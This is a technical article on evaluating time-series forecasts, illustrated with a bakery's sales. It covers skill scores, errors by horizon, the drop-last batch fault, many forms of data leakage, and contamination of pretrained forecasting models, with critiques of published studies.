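Under the geometric mean, a model with zero error on one task gets a perfect overall score, however badly it does on the others. Shchur and colleagues therefore limit every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. If a model crashes or runs out of time, they give it the seasonal naive method's error, so that it can't improve its score by skipping difficult tasks.

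The analyst should average the errors on each product before taking the ratio. A ratio for each day would be unstable, because the naive forecast is sometimes exactly right, which would mean dividing by zero. A skill score gives every product equal weight, so a roll that sells two a day counts as much as a loaf that sells 500. If the shop cares about total waste, it should also report the total absolute error divided by total sales.

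### Errors by step

A single average over all 28 steps hides how the error changes with the horizon. On a random walk whose daily changes have variance $\sigma^2$, the naive forecast's expected squared error at step $h$ is $h\sigma^2$, because the variances of the daily changes add up. Over 28 steps these errors sum to $(1 + 2 + \dots + 28)\,\sigma^2 = 406\sigma^2$, and the last seven steps contribute $175\sigma^2$, or 43% of the total.

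| Steps | Share of squared error | Share of absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 7% | 13% |
| 8 to 14 | 19% | 23% |
| 15 to 21 | 31% | 29% |
| 22 to 28 | 43% | 35% |

On a series with errors like these, a model that cut the squared error by 20 percent over the first week and matched the naive forecast afterwards would lower the average by only 1.4 percent. A model that cut it by 3.2 percent over the last week alone would lower the average by the same amount. If the shop bakes each morning from tomorrow's forecast, the first model is far more useful. Absolute errors grow with the square root of the step, so later weeks count for less in their average, but a 20 percent cut over the first week would still lower it by only 2.7 percent.

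Errors on real data also tend to grow the further ahead a model forecasts. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (Krupakar and Kandappan, 2025) plots the squared error at each step for a range of neural forecasters on data from electrical transformers. The error rose steadily along the horizon for all but two of them.

The shop can report errors for steps 1 to 7, 8 to 14, 15 to 21 and 22 to 28, with a skill score against the seasonal naive forecast for each block. Each block contains every day of the week, so differences between days don't distort the comparison. If the shop needs one number, it can average the skill over the steps that affect its orders.

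### The drop-last fault

Neural networks process data in groups called *batches*. If the test has 1,000 forecasts and the batch size is 32, there are 31 full batches and 8 forecasts left over. Data-loading software has an option, usually named `drop_last`, to discard the incomplete batch. Discarding it does little harm in training, but in a test it leaves those 8 forecasts out of the score.

The test code for Informer, a well-known neural forecaster from 2021, discarded the last batch of forecasts if it was incomplete, and many later projects copied that code. ETTh1, a popular benchmark of hourly transformer readings, has a four-month test period of 2,880 hours, which gives 2,785 forecasts of 96 steps. The code drops one of these with a batch size of 32, 225 with a batch size of 256, and 737, more than a quarter, with a batch size of 1,024. When the forecasts are in date order, the dropped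 ones are always the latest, furthest from the training data. Two models with different batch sizes can therefore be scored on different dates, and changing the batch size can improve a score without improving the model.

*SparseTSF* (2024), which proposes a very small forecaster, reports that the fault greatly improved scores on ETTh1 and the related dataset ETTh2 when batches were large, but had little effect on the other datasets. The model still does well in the paper's corrected results.

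In a November 2026 paper, Ait Yahia and colleagues audited the official code of 16 forecasting models and found that the fault was still common. Six repositories dropped the last test batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN, xPatch and RTSF, though RTSF's code is older than the first reports of the fault. S-Mamba also had the option to drop the last batch turned on, but it tested with a batch size of 1, so it lost nothing. xPatch keeps the option on to match published baselines and points readers to separate results without it. Ait Yahia and colleagues advise using only corrected results when comparing papers.

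The shop can detect the fault by counting the saved forecasts, which should total 1,456 for each product and seed. The analyst should also average over forecasts rather than batches, because otherwise a last batch of 8 would count as much as a full batch of 32.

### Ranking models by average squared error

Since Informer, most papers on long-horizon neural forecasting have used the same few datasets and horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and have ranked models by mean squared and mean absolute error over all test forecasts. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that researchers now optimise for these tables rather than for useful forecasts. In a typical table they reproduce, three recent methods have mean squared errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 at 96 steps. Changing the random seed alone can cause larger differences. In the seed study described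 earlier, the neural forecaster's error had a standard deviation of 0.004 across seeds at the same horizon on similar data.

Test settings can also matter more than the model. In the results that Ait Yahia and colleagues collected for hourly road traffic, extending one model's input from 96 to 720 hours cut its squared error by 0.080, from 0.486 to 0.406. The best and worst of six models with equal inputs differed by only 0.032.

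Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose judging forecasts by how close they are to the actual values, whether they preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and how useful they are for decisions. They also suggest looking at the errors of individual test windows, because a few windows with abrupt changes can dominate the average. They don't test whether their approach selects better models. Their argument that squared error penalises a model for deliberately smoothing over outliers is weak, because if nobody can predict the outliers, every model misses them, and a smooth forecast has the lowest expected squared error.

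Squared error has the opposite problem, because it favours forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose a festival will add 10 loaves to sales on either day 20 or day 21, with equal odds. A forecast of 5 extra loaves on both days has a total squared error of 50 either way. A forecast of 10 extra loaves on day 20 is exactly right half the time and has an error of 200 the other half, for an average of 100. The smooth forecast has half the average error, although it describes something that will never happen. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) argues that this kind of scoring, not weak models, makes forecasts look too smooth at long horizons. The smooth forecast is fine for ordering flour but misleading for deciding how many bakers to have in on the busiest day. Quantile forecasts help because they show that either day could be busy.

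*TS-Fault* (2026) tests forecasters on data with simulated faults, such as a frozen sensor, and argues that the best model on clean data may not be the best one to deploy. *It's TIME* (2026) argues that a squared error has no intuitive meaning by itself. It groups its test cases by features such as the strength of the trend and seasonality, so that readers can see where each model does well.

The most direct check is to work out, for each origin, what the shop would have ordered based on the forecasts, then add up the cost of unsold loaves and missed sales. The ranking by cost can differ from the ranking by accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of the M5 Walmart data in which simple methods could do better than complex machine-learning models when the researchers looked at stock levels instead of forecast errors.

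## Leakage: when the model sees the future

*Leakage* occurs when a forecast uses information from after the forecast origin. It usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be in use. Keeping the training dates before the test dates prevents only the most obvious kind. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately added leaks to stock-picking models, one at a time, on the same chronological splits. Some leaks had almost no effect, while others turned mediocre results into implausibly good ones.

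*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for networks that change over time, defines a rule that covers most cases. Each value has a date it describes and a date it becomes available, and a test may use only values available by the origin. If the shop's invoice for day 705 arrives on day 715, the model can't use it at origin 710. Filtering by the date printed on the invoice would include the invoice too early.

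### Windows cut before the data are split

Suppose the analyst cuts the shop's whole series into 84-day windows (56 days of inputs and 28 of targets) and puts a random 20 percent of them in the test set. About 96 percent of the test windows will share 83 of their 84 days with a training window that starts one day earlier or later. A flexible model can score well by memorising what happened on those shared days.

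Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested how the order of cutting windows and splitting the data affects an LSTM's measured error, using one series of 1,462 daily temperatures. In the leaky version, they cut the windows first and then split them. In the clean version, they split the series first and cut windows separately inside each part. They tested both versions with a two-way split in date order (80 percent training, 20 percent test), a three-way split with a validation set, and unshuffled 10-fold cross-validation, running each set-up 10 times. The table shows how much lower the error was in the leaky version.

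| Days of inputs | Days ahead | Two-way split | Three-way split | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

We should expect the small effect under the simple splits, because windows split in date order can leak only around the boundaries. With forecasts one day ahead, they leak nothing. The first test windows take some inputs from the training period, but they would do the same in real use.

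The 20 percent figures are harder to explain, because only about two dozen of the roughly 1,300 training windows in each fold overlap the test block, which seems too few for such a large effect. The clean score two days ahead also varied widely between runs (mean 2.09, standard deviation 0.47). Even the clean 10-fold version trains on data from after the test block, so it isn't a walk-forward test. The study covers only one model and one series, so it is weak evidence of how large the leak is elsewhere.

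The fix is to cut new windows at each origin, or to keep one table of windows and apply the training cut-off to each window's last target date.

### Scaling over the whole series

Neural networks usually need inputs on a standard scale, so analysts subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If they compute both from the whole series, the training data contain information from the test period. Suppose bread sales average 40 a day up to day 710, 60 a day afterwards, and 47 a day over the whole series. A scaled value of zero then stands for 47 loaves instead of 40. Any model that pulls its forecasts towards zero, as regularised models do, is therefore pushed towards the later sales level.

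The damage from scaling on the full sample depends on how much the data shift. In a small classification example with strongly shifted groups, *Model validation in machine learning* reports an accuracy of 88.3 percent with scaling on all 240 rows and 82.5 percent with scaling on the training rows only. Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect on the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by its variability. Across four kinds of nonlinear model, scaling on the full sample raised the ratio by 0.09 on average for US stocks and lowered it by 0.01 for Chinese ones. Most of their inputs were returns and ratios, which have no strong trend, and tree-based models hardly react to rescaling.

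The scaling constants should come only from data up to the origin, which takes one extra line of code. The same goes for summary features, such as the strength of a series' trend, and for filling gaps. If the till was broken on day 710 and the analyst fills in the average of days 709 and 711, a forecast made from day 710 uses an input that includes the next day's sales.

### Smoothing and decomposition

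Smoothing a series before splitting it is much more dangerous. Take white noise, a series of independent random values $x_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$, which nobody can predict. A centred seven-day average replaces each value with the mean of itself, the three days before and the three days after:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=-3}^{3} x_{t+j}$$

The averages for two neighbouring days share six of their seven values. Their covariance is therefore $6\sigma^2/49$, while each has a variance of $7\sigma^2/49$, so their correlation is 6/7. A model that forecasts tomorrow's average from today's explains

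$$R^2 = \left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^2 = \frac{36}{49} \approx 73\%$$

of the variance of the smoothed series. Its ability to predict the real values is zero. With a long history of averages as inputs, the apparent figure can approach 86 percent.

The false skill has a recognisable pattern. Averages $h$ days apart share $7-h$ values, so the variance explained falls quickly and reaches zero at the length of the smoothing window:

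| Days ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance "explained" | 73% | 51% | 33% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 0% |

Scoring against the raw series does not remove the leak if the inputs are still centred averages. Suppose the shop sold 31, 44, 38, 40, 35, 42 and 50 loaves on days 705 to 711. The seven-day centred average for day 708 is 40. At origin 710, a model that has this average and the raw sales for days 705 to 710, which add up to 230, can compute the sales for day 711 exactly: 7 × 40 − 230 = 50. A linear model would easily learn this formula from the training data.

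A trailing average is safe as an input because it covers only the past seven days, but it is a poor target. Six of the seven values in tomorrow's trailing average are already known, so even white noise would look predictable. The analyst should smooth only past values and score the forecasts against the raw series.

*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) sorts common smoothers by the data they need. Trailing averages and exponential smoothing use only past values but lag behind the series. Kernel smoothing and LOESS, which fits local curves, need data on both sides of the point being smoothed, and Fourier and wavelet methods need the whole series. The paper's method fits smoothing curves inside a rolling window of past values and picks the amount of smoothing by how well one-step forecasts match the raw data.

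A two-sided filter can also be safe if the analyst reruns it whenever an observation arrives. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from virus levels in wastewater, does this and uses a fitted polynomial near the end of the series, where the filter has no later points. But each rerun changes the smoothed values for recent days. Each training window should contain the values as they stood when the window ended. Otherwise, the model learns from cleaner inputs than it will get in use.

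*Decomposition* breaks a series into slow and fast components, which researchers forecast separately. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) lists many papers that decomposed the full series before splitting it into training and test sets, and notes that each new data point changes the components at earlier times. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that the components from one popular wavelet method always depend on later values.

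*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes three ways to avoid leakage from decomposition. The analyst can decompose only the model's input window, decompose all the data up to the forecast origin and use the latest part, or extend the series with forecasts before decomposing it. *VMDNet* (2025) decomposes only the input window. All three methods need a new decomposition at every origin, which is probably one reason why researchers skip them.

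Zhang and colleagues measured how much a three-day leak raises a model's Sharpe ratio. They used 439 US and 186 Chinese stocks and tested the models in each year from 2016 to 2024. Without leaks, the Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.20 to 0.93. They then replaced each rolling statistic, such as a 20-day average, with its value from three days later. The ratio rose by 17 to 22 for linear and boosted-tree models and by 5 to 13 for an LSTM and a transformer. No real strategy comes near such figures, so a leak of this size is easy to spot. A weaker leak could produce a believable Sharpe ratio of 2.

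### Retraining on targets that have not happened yet

If the analyst retrains on day 717, only the first seven of the 28 targets for the forecast made on day 710 are known. Test code has the whole series in memory, though, so it can use all 28 by mistake. The same mistake can occur in *test-time adaptation* methods, which make small corrections to a trained forecaster between full retrainings as new observations arrive.

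Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, built a test that releases the targets of each forecast only after a set delay. Each forecast covered 24 steps, so avoiding leakage required a delay of at least 24 steps. For comparison, they ran a leaky version that released all 24 targets after one step. They used five standard datasets: two from electricity transformers, and one each on weather, electricity use and road traffic.

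One of the methods was a simple corrector that adds a running average of recent errors to each new forecast. In the leaky version, that average includes errors for the next 23 hours, which indicate whether the forecast will be too high or too low. The table shows the squared errors for this corrector and for a linear filter that adapts quickly.

| Corrector | Data | Forecaster | Leaky | Honest | Naive forecast |
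|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | ETTh2 (hourly) | Linear model | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Running average | ETTh2 (hourly) | Transformer | 0.63 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Fast linear filter | ETTm1 (15-minute) | Transformer | 0.46 | 0.81 | 1.80 |

The errors measured without leakage are 83, 110 and 76 percent higher than those measured with it. On the hourly data, the leak also reversed the model's ranking against the naive forecast.

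Fentazi and colleagues then ran four published adaptation methods, TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA, using each method's own code and releasing true values only once they would have been available. On ETTm1 all four improved on the unadapted model, and DynaTTA cut its error from 1.52 to 0.62. But the seasonal naive forecast had an error of 0.96, lower than the other three methods. On the remaining four datasets, the largest significant improvement from any method was 0.5 percent, and on each dataset at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse. The researchers did not run these four methods with the leak, so the 110 percent figure applies only to simple correctors. The audit is good evidence that adaptation often improves forecasts little on these datasets, but it gives no evidence that the original papers leaked.

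Real data can arrive later than the shortest delay that avoids leakage, for instance if a shop corrects its stock counts once a month. On ETTh2, COSA's error rose from 1.73 at a delay of 24 steps to 2.13 at 96, while the unadapted model's error stayed at 1.37. Fentazi and colleagues recommend reporting results at the shortest leak-free delay and at least one longer delay, with naive forecasts and the unadapted model in the same table.

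Newer methods are designed to adapt the model before all of a forecast's targets are known. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes several, including one that learns from the targets observed so far and uses estimates for the rest. Another compares the latest inputs with those of the most recent forecast whose targets are all known, and adjusts the model according to the difference.

### Covariates known only afterwards

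Outside variables, or *covariates*, leak when the test uses a value that nobody had at the origin. The shop's sales depend on the weather, and weather records contain the measured temperature for every past day. On Sunday the shop has only a forecast of Thursday's temperature. A test that uses the measured temperature makes the sales forecast look more accurate than it will be in practice, so the analyst needs an archive of old weather forecasts. If no archive exists, the test can use only temperatures up to the origin.

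The timing within a day matters too. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole day. It can't run before midnight, so if the staff who need the forecast work from nine to five, they get it on the day it predicts, which makes it a same-day model in practice.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of leakage with a rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067 percent when Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next market opening. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Matching by date placed them before that day's closing price, which they could not have influenced.

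Zhang and colleagues tested a similar error, in which a model uses a day's high, low and closing prices but trades at that day's opening price. The error raised the Sharpe ratio by 5 to 6 points even for a fixed rule that buys recent winners, and by up to 26 points for the trained models. Trading at the same day's close, which is also not strictly possible, made little difference.

### Economic data that are later revised

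Statistical agencies publish a first estimate and then correct it, sometimes for years. A database downloaded today contains the corrected figures, so a test that forecasts from 2010 uses numbers published much later. Filtering by date doesn't help, because a corrected figure keeps the date of the period it describes. A database of *vintages* solves this by storing every published version with its publication date. For US data, the usual one is ALFRED, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

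Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, used ALFRED to test whether revised data flatter machine-learning forecasts of US inflation. They compared four traditional models with four learned ones at horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months. One of the traditional models was the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from current inflation and unemployment. They refitted every model each month on an expanding window, which gave just over 200 forecasts per horizon. They ran everything twice, once with the predictors as first published and once with revised predictors, and scored both versions against the final inflation figures. These are the root mean squared errors at 12 months, in percentage points:

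| Model | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression on nine predictors | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.30 | 1.45 |

The naive forecast and the Phillips curve performed about the same with revised and real-time data, because inflation and unemployment figures are revised little. The linear regression also used output, payrolls and a second price index, which are revised a lot. It beat the naive forecast comfortably with revised data but lost to it with real-time data. Gradient boosting did better with real-time data. Agyekum and Obese found no significant difference between the two kinds of data for any model, after setting aside one faulty test statistic.

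The revised data also changed which predictors the random forest relied on. At the three-month horizon, the second price index was the most important predictor with revised data, with an average effect on the forecast of 0.78 points, compared with 0.04 points with real-time data. An analyst who inspected only the revised-data model would recommend watching an index that was not yet reliable when forecasters needed it.

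The largest revision to annual output growth in the study's data is 15 percentage points, far larger than real revisions. Agyekum and Obese attribute it to an update of the national accounts in 2023. That update changed the base year, and dividing a figure on the new base by one on the old base produces a false jump. If such jumps got into the real-time predictors, they would exaggerate both the regression's losses and the fall in the price index's importance.

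Gradient boosting's results are also suspicious. Its squared error was 16 percent higher than the naive forecast's at 3 months, but 51 percent lower at 6 months and 63 percent lower at 12. It may be better at long horizons, but a missing gap would produce the same pattern. Without a gap, the latest 11 training examples at the 12-month horizon have targets from after the origin, and the description of the test doesn't include one.

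### One series revealing another's future

In a global model, the training data from one series can reveal what happened to another. Suppose the shop has two branches, the first with records to day 1,095 and the second to day 900. If the analyst holds out the last 28 days of each, the second branch's test period is days 873 to 900, and the training data include the first branch's sales on those days. If a snowstorm closed the town on day 880, a model with the date as an input can learn this from the first branch and predict it for the second, using information that a real forecast made on day 872 would not have had.

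Splitting each series by percentage also leaks future data whenever the series have different lengths. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this can easily happen with the M3 and M4 competition data, whose series end on different dates. Using a single calendar cut-off for all series prevents it. Pretraining on a large collection of series can leak in the same way, on a larger scale.

Estimated links between series can also leak future information, although the effect may be small. When Zhang and colleagues used later returns to decide which stocks counted as related, the Sharpe ratio rose by only about 0.1 on average.

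Choosing which series to test can also leak information from the future. Wang's 56 stocks were the largest US companies at the time of the study. Equal holdings of them through 2020 returned 40.1 percent, against 17.2 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because companies that did badly had dropped off the list. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested only products it still sells on day 1,095. Those products sold well, so the test would leave out the declines that are hardest to forecast.

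### Tuning on the test results

An analyst who chooses settings by their test score causes leakage. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulates a researcher who tries many trading strategies on white noise and keeps the best. On the data used for choosing, the winner's score rose with the number of strategies, consistent with Li's estimate for tuning. On a separate walk-forward period, it stayed near 0.8 standard errors, the average absolute score expected from chance alone, however many strategies the researcher tried.

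Nested tuning keeps the choice of settings inside the loop, but a person can still read the final score, add a feature and run the test again. After a few weeks of this, the test period has become tuning data, though nothing in the code shows it. The shop could develop its model on the first 36 origins, skip the next three, whose forecasts overlap the later test days, and run the last 13 origins once. It should also log every run.

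### Checks that find leaks

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that periodic retraining makes it hard to separate training code from testing code, so analysts often have to trust their software. Analysts can run a few tests so that they rely less on trust.

The most useful is the random-number check for recursive forecasts, extended to the whole pipeline and to outside variables:

1. Run the whole pipeline at one origin, including scaling, feature construction, tuning and training, and save the forecasts.
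2. Replace every value that became available after the origin with a random one, in the covariates as well as the sales.
3. Run the pipeline again with the same random seed. Every forecast should be identical.
4. Delete the later rows altogether and run it a third time.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses replacement and deletion to check automatically written trading signals. Deletion catches code whose results depend on the length of the data. In Python's NumPy library, for instance, looking up the value 200 days before day 50 returns a value from near the end of the series instead of an error.

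The altered data must begin right after a real forecast origin. Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs of trading agents that made decisions every fifth day. When he cut the data 30, 55 and 80 percent of the way through each period, the check missed 12. All 12 were one-day leaks in the 2026 data, where none of the cuts fell on a decision day. Moving each cut to the nearest decision day caught all 48, with no false alarms. The shop forecasts on Sundays, so a cut on a Wednesday could miss a leak that reaches one day ahead. Planting a known leak first, such as a centred average, is a good way to test whether the check works.

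This check can't detect revised data, because the corrected figures carry dates from before the origin and stay in place. It also misses a bad choice of products, settings tuned on the test data, and smoothed targets. To catch the last two, the analyst can run the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, on simulated random walks, where no model should beat the naive forecast on the raw values by more than luck allows. Using 20 simulated series instead of one makes it easier to rule out luck. If the procedure scores forecasts against a smoothed series, the simulation will show a large gain that would be impossible on the raw values.

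The surest test for leakage is to forecast events that have not happened yet. *TS-Arena* (2025), a public platform for comparing forecasters, accepts forecasts only before the outcomes exist, which rules out leakage by design. The shop can do the same by saving its forecasts every Sunday for three months and comparing their skill score with the one from the walk-forward test. A much lower live score may be due to a change in customers' behaviour, but the analyst should look for a leak first.

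## Pretrained forecasters that have already seen the test data

The training cut-off protects a walk-forward test because the analyst refits the model at each origin and controls what it trains on, but a pretrained forecaster has finished training before the test begins. If the analyst moves the origin from day 1,067 back to day 710, the model receives a shorter sales history as input, but its weights stay the same, and they may hold information from long after day 710. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *parametric leakage* and distinguishes it from *feature leakage*, where the inputs contain later information. The random-number check can't detect parametric leakage, because replacing the shop's later sales doesn't change weights that somebody else has already trained.

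### What the model may have seen

Suppose an analyst tests a pretrained forecaster on a city's daily electricity demand in 2024. The model's training data might include those figures, in which case its forecasts may be partly memorized.

The training data might instead include the city's demand only up to the end of 2023. This is not leakage for origins in 2024, since ARIMA trains on the same history, but it would be for origins in 2023. Even with only 2024 origins, the score doesn't measure how well the model forecasts a series it wasn't trained on, and the model has an unfair advantage over pretrained models that weren't trained on this series.

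A model that never saw this city's demand may still have trained on a neighbouring city's demand in 2024, which rose and fell with the same weather. Information about the snowstorm leaked from one of the shop's branches to the other in the same way. Shocks such as the pandemic make this leakage worse because they affect thousands of series at once. *TS-Arena* gives the example of bus and metro passenger counts from the same period.

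The shop has never published its sales, so only related series could leak into its test.

### The October 2025 overlap study

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models*, traced which datasets the developers of 15 pretrained models had used for training and which for testing. No developer had used the same data for both, but one model's training data were often another's test data. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that Chronos and TimesFM used only for testing, so it isn't a fair test for comparing the two pairs. Only 7 percent of the datasets had never served for pretraining or fine-tuning. Some overlaps are also hard to spot because the same data appear under different names. Elecdemand, for instance, is part of the Australian dataset divided by 1,000.

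Meyer and colleagues then looked at a published benchmark that had accidentally included three datasets that some of its models (TimesFM, UniTS and TTM) had trained on. They report that the exposed models had a "47% - 184%" lower mean squared error than the best unexposed ones. On the clean datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3 to 14 percent.

An error can't fall by more than 100 percent, and the paper doesn't show the calculation. The figure makes sense if they divided the difference by the exposed model's error instead of the rival's:

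$$\text{advantage} = \frac{E_{\text{unexposed}} - E_{\text{exposed}}}{E_{\text{exposed}}}$$

On that reading, which is an inference, the figures convert as follows:

| Reported advantage | Rival's error, if the leader's is 1 | Leader's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.003 | 0.3% |
| 14% | 1.14 | 12% |
| 47% | 1.47 | 32% |
| 184% | 2.84 | 65% |

A fall of 32 to 65 percent is still very large. But the leaked and clean results come from different datasets, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge, and pretrained models may do better on some kinds of data even without a leak.

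The other example, from the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval, compares the original Moirai model, whose training data overlapped slightly with the benchmark, with a version trained on data that had no overlap. The original's average percentage error was 7.6 points lower at short horizons and, for the largest model, 59 points lower at the longest. The evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest, because the two versions' training data differed in more than the overlap. On one taxi dataset, the original also did worse at medium horizons at all three model sizes. The table of results contains the same twelve numbers under two different datasets, which must be a copying error.

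### A smaller effect on rain gauges

A more careful measurement found that contamination helped much less. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared US rain gauges whose records are in Chronos's published training files with nearby gauges whose records are not, using data from 2010 to 2014 for both. They matched 299 of 300 test windows to the training files value by value.

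Chronos forecast the gauges in its training data slightly worse than other gauges at all four model sizes, even after an adjustment for how much rain there was to predict. The comparison therefore shows no benefit from exposure. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with exposure reducing the error by at most 5.7 percent.

One likely reason is that Chronos was trained very little on each record. Yang and colleagues estimate that its training sampled each day of these records about once. They also continued training six models on data with copies of some series added. The copies had to appear between 8 and 80 times before five of the models forecast them measurably better than unseen series, and the sixth, Moirai, showed no effect even at 320. A popular dataset included in a training collection under several names could appear more often than a rain gauge record does.

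The study covers one variable and one family of exposed models. It also can't show how much related series help, because both groups of gauges benefit from them. The unexposed gauges were typically 39 km from an exposed one and recorded many of the same storms. According to Yang and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues estimated the effect of related series separately by training a small transformer with and without correlated series from the same period, and found that including them changed its error by about 12 percent on average.

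### Why a low loss does not reveal leakage

A low error on a dataset is a poor sign of leakage, because errors differ far more between series than a leak is likely to change them. Suppose a model has a MASE of 0.3 on a smooth seasonal series it has never seen, and would have 1.0 on an erratic one. If training on the erratic series cut that to 0.8, the smooth series would still have the lower error and so look like the leaked one.

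Yang and colleagues tested four loss-based detectors on pairs of rain-gauge windows, one that was in the model's training data and one that was not. The detectors picked the one from the training data 48 to 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, propose a different signal. They briefly fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset and measure how much the loss falls for each unit of change in the weights:

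$$a_t = \frac{(\ell_0 - \ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t}$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $\ell_t$ is the loss after $t$ rounds, and $w_t$ is how far the weights have moved. A model that has already learned the dataset should need only a small adjustment. Since easy datasets also produce quick gains, Li and colleagues compare the result with those of similar models that did not train on the data. Across six models and 187 datasets, this method did better than ten other detectors. But they rely solely on the developers' documentation to identify which models are exposed, so the method learns from the same records it is supposed to check.

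On the rain gauges, the weight-movement signal failed too, although it and the loss-based detectors all detected planted exact copies. These methods can catch heavy repetition, but a negative result doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the data.

### Declared overlap

The easiest remedy is to ask developers which datasets they trained on and leave those out of the comparison. Benchmarks such as fev-bench use these reports. The method requires complete documentation and consistent dataset names, and it can't account for test series that are related to the training data. It can also leave very little to test on. The original Moirai had trained on 132 of the 137 datasets in Li and colleagues' main pool, which includes a public pretraining collection.

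GIFT-Eval supplies a training collection that doesn't overlap with its test data. This helps only if developers train their models on that collection alone, which limits how much data they can use.

### Dates after the training cut-off

If every test date falls after the model finished training, its weights can't contain the test values or anything else from the same period. When the developer doesn't publish a training cut-off, the release date is a safe substitute.

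Testing a pretrained forecaster only on data from after its release can shorten the test. Suppose the shop's 1,095 days of data end on Sunday, 29 November 2026, so that its 52 origins run from 9 November 2025 to 1 November 2026. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so all 52 origins can be used. Timestral, another forecaster, came out on 15 October 2026, which leaves three origins, and their forecasts overlap.

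*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a dataset built to make such tests repeatable. It has 190 series (weekly Google search interest, daily commodity prices and daily exchange rates) with dated descriptions of related news, and software can extend it as new models appear. For each three months, finding and checking the news costs about $0.70 per series, or $133 for the whole set.

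They used 120 of the search series to compare errors before and after June 2024, the training cut-off of two large language models:

| Model | Type | MASE before | MASE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained forecaster | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai 2.0 | Pretrained forecaster | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

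(The paper's figure of 14.81 percent for Gemini doesn't match its reported errors.) The two forecasters serve as a control because their documented training data exclude these series in both periods. Their stable errors suggest that the later period was not much harder to forecast. Gemini looked better than TimesFM before the cut-off and worse after it. Leakage may not explain all of the language models' decline, because after the cut-off they also lack background knowledge of recent events before the forecast origin, which a forecaster could legitimately use.

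A before-and-after comparison can mislead without a control. In the rain-gauge study, Chronos's error was about 8 percent lower on data from after its release than on unexposed gauges from 2010 to 2014, because the later rainfall was easier to predict. The shop should therefore compare the model's skill score relative to ARIMA before and after the release date, not its raw error. If the skill score drops sharply at that date, the earlier score is suspect.

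### Fresh datasets

TIME, the benchmark in *It's TIME*, uses 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included. Evaluators don't have to wait for new data, and many of the series are long enough for a proper rolling test. But collecting and cleaning the data takes a lot of work, including human review of each dataset, and the benefit fades once the data are public because later models can train on them.

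The paper's claim that its tests are free of leakage is too strong. Most of the data, including US oil prices, interest rates and employment figures, come from public sources, so a developer could have downloaded them whether or not another benchmark used them. The paper also warns in its appendix that strong dependence over time can leak information even between datasets from separate periods.

Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex performed best of the 12 pretrained models on TIME. Newer versions consistently beat older ones, which the paper takes as proof of real progress. Leakage could produce the same pattern, because newer models tend to be trained on more data with later cut-offs. TIME scores every model against the seasonal naive forecast and does not include ARIMA, ETS or Theta.

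### Forecasts registered before the outcome

A live test of this kind rules out leakage. Unlike a test on dates after the cut-off, it also stops an analyst from rerunning a model after seeing its score. Live tests differ in strictness. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) logs 96-hour forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity a few hours after each midnight origin, when most but not all of the outcomes are still unknown. TS-Arena closes submissions before the next observation arrives, which can be within 15 minutes.

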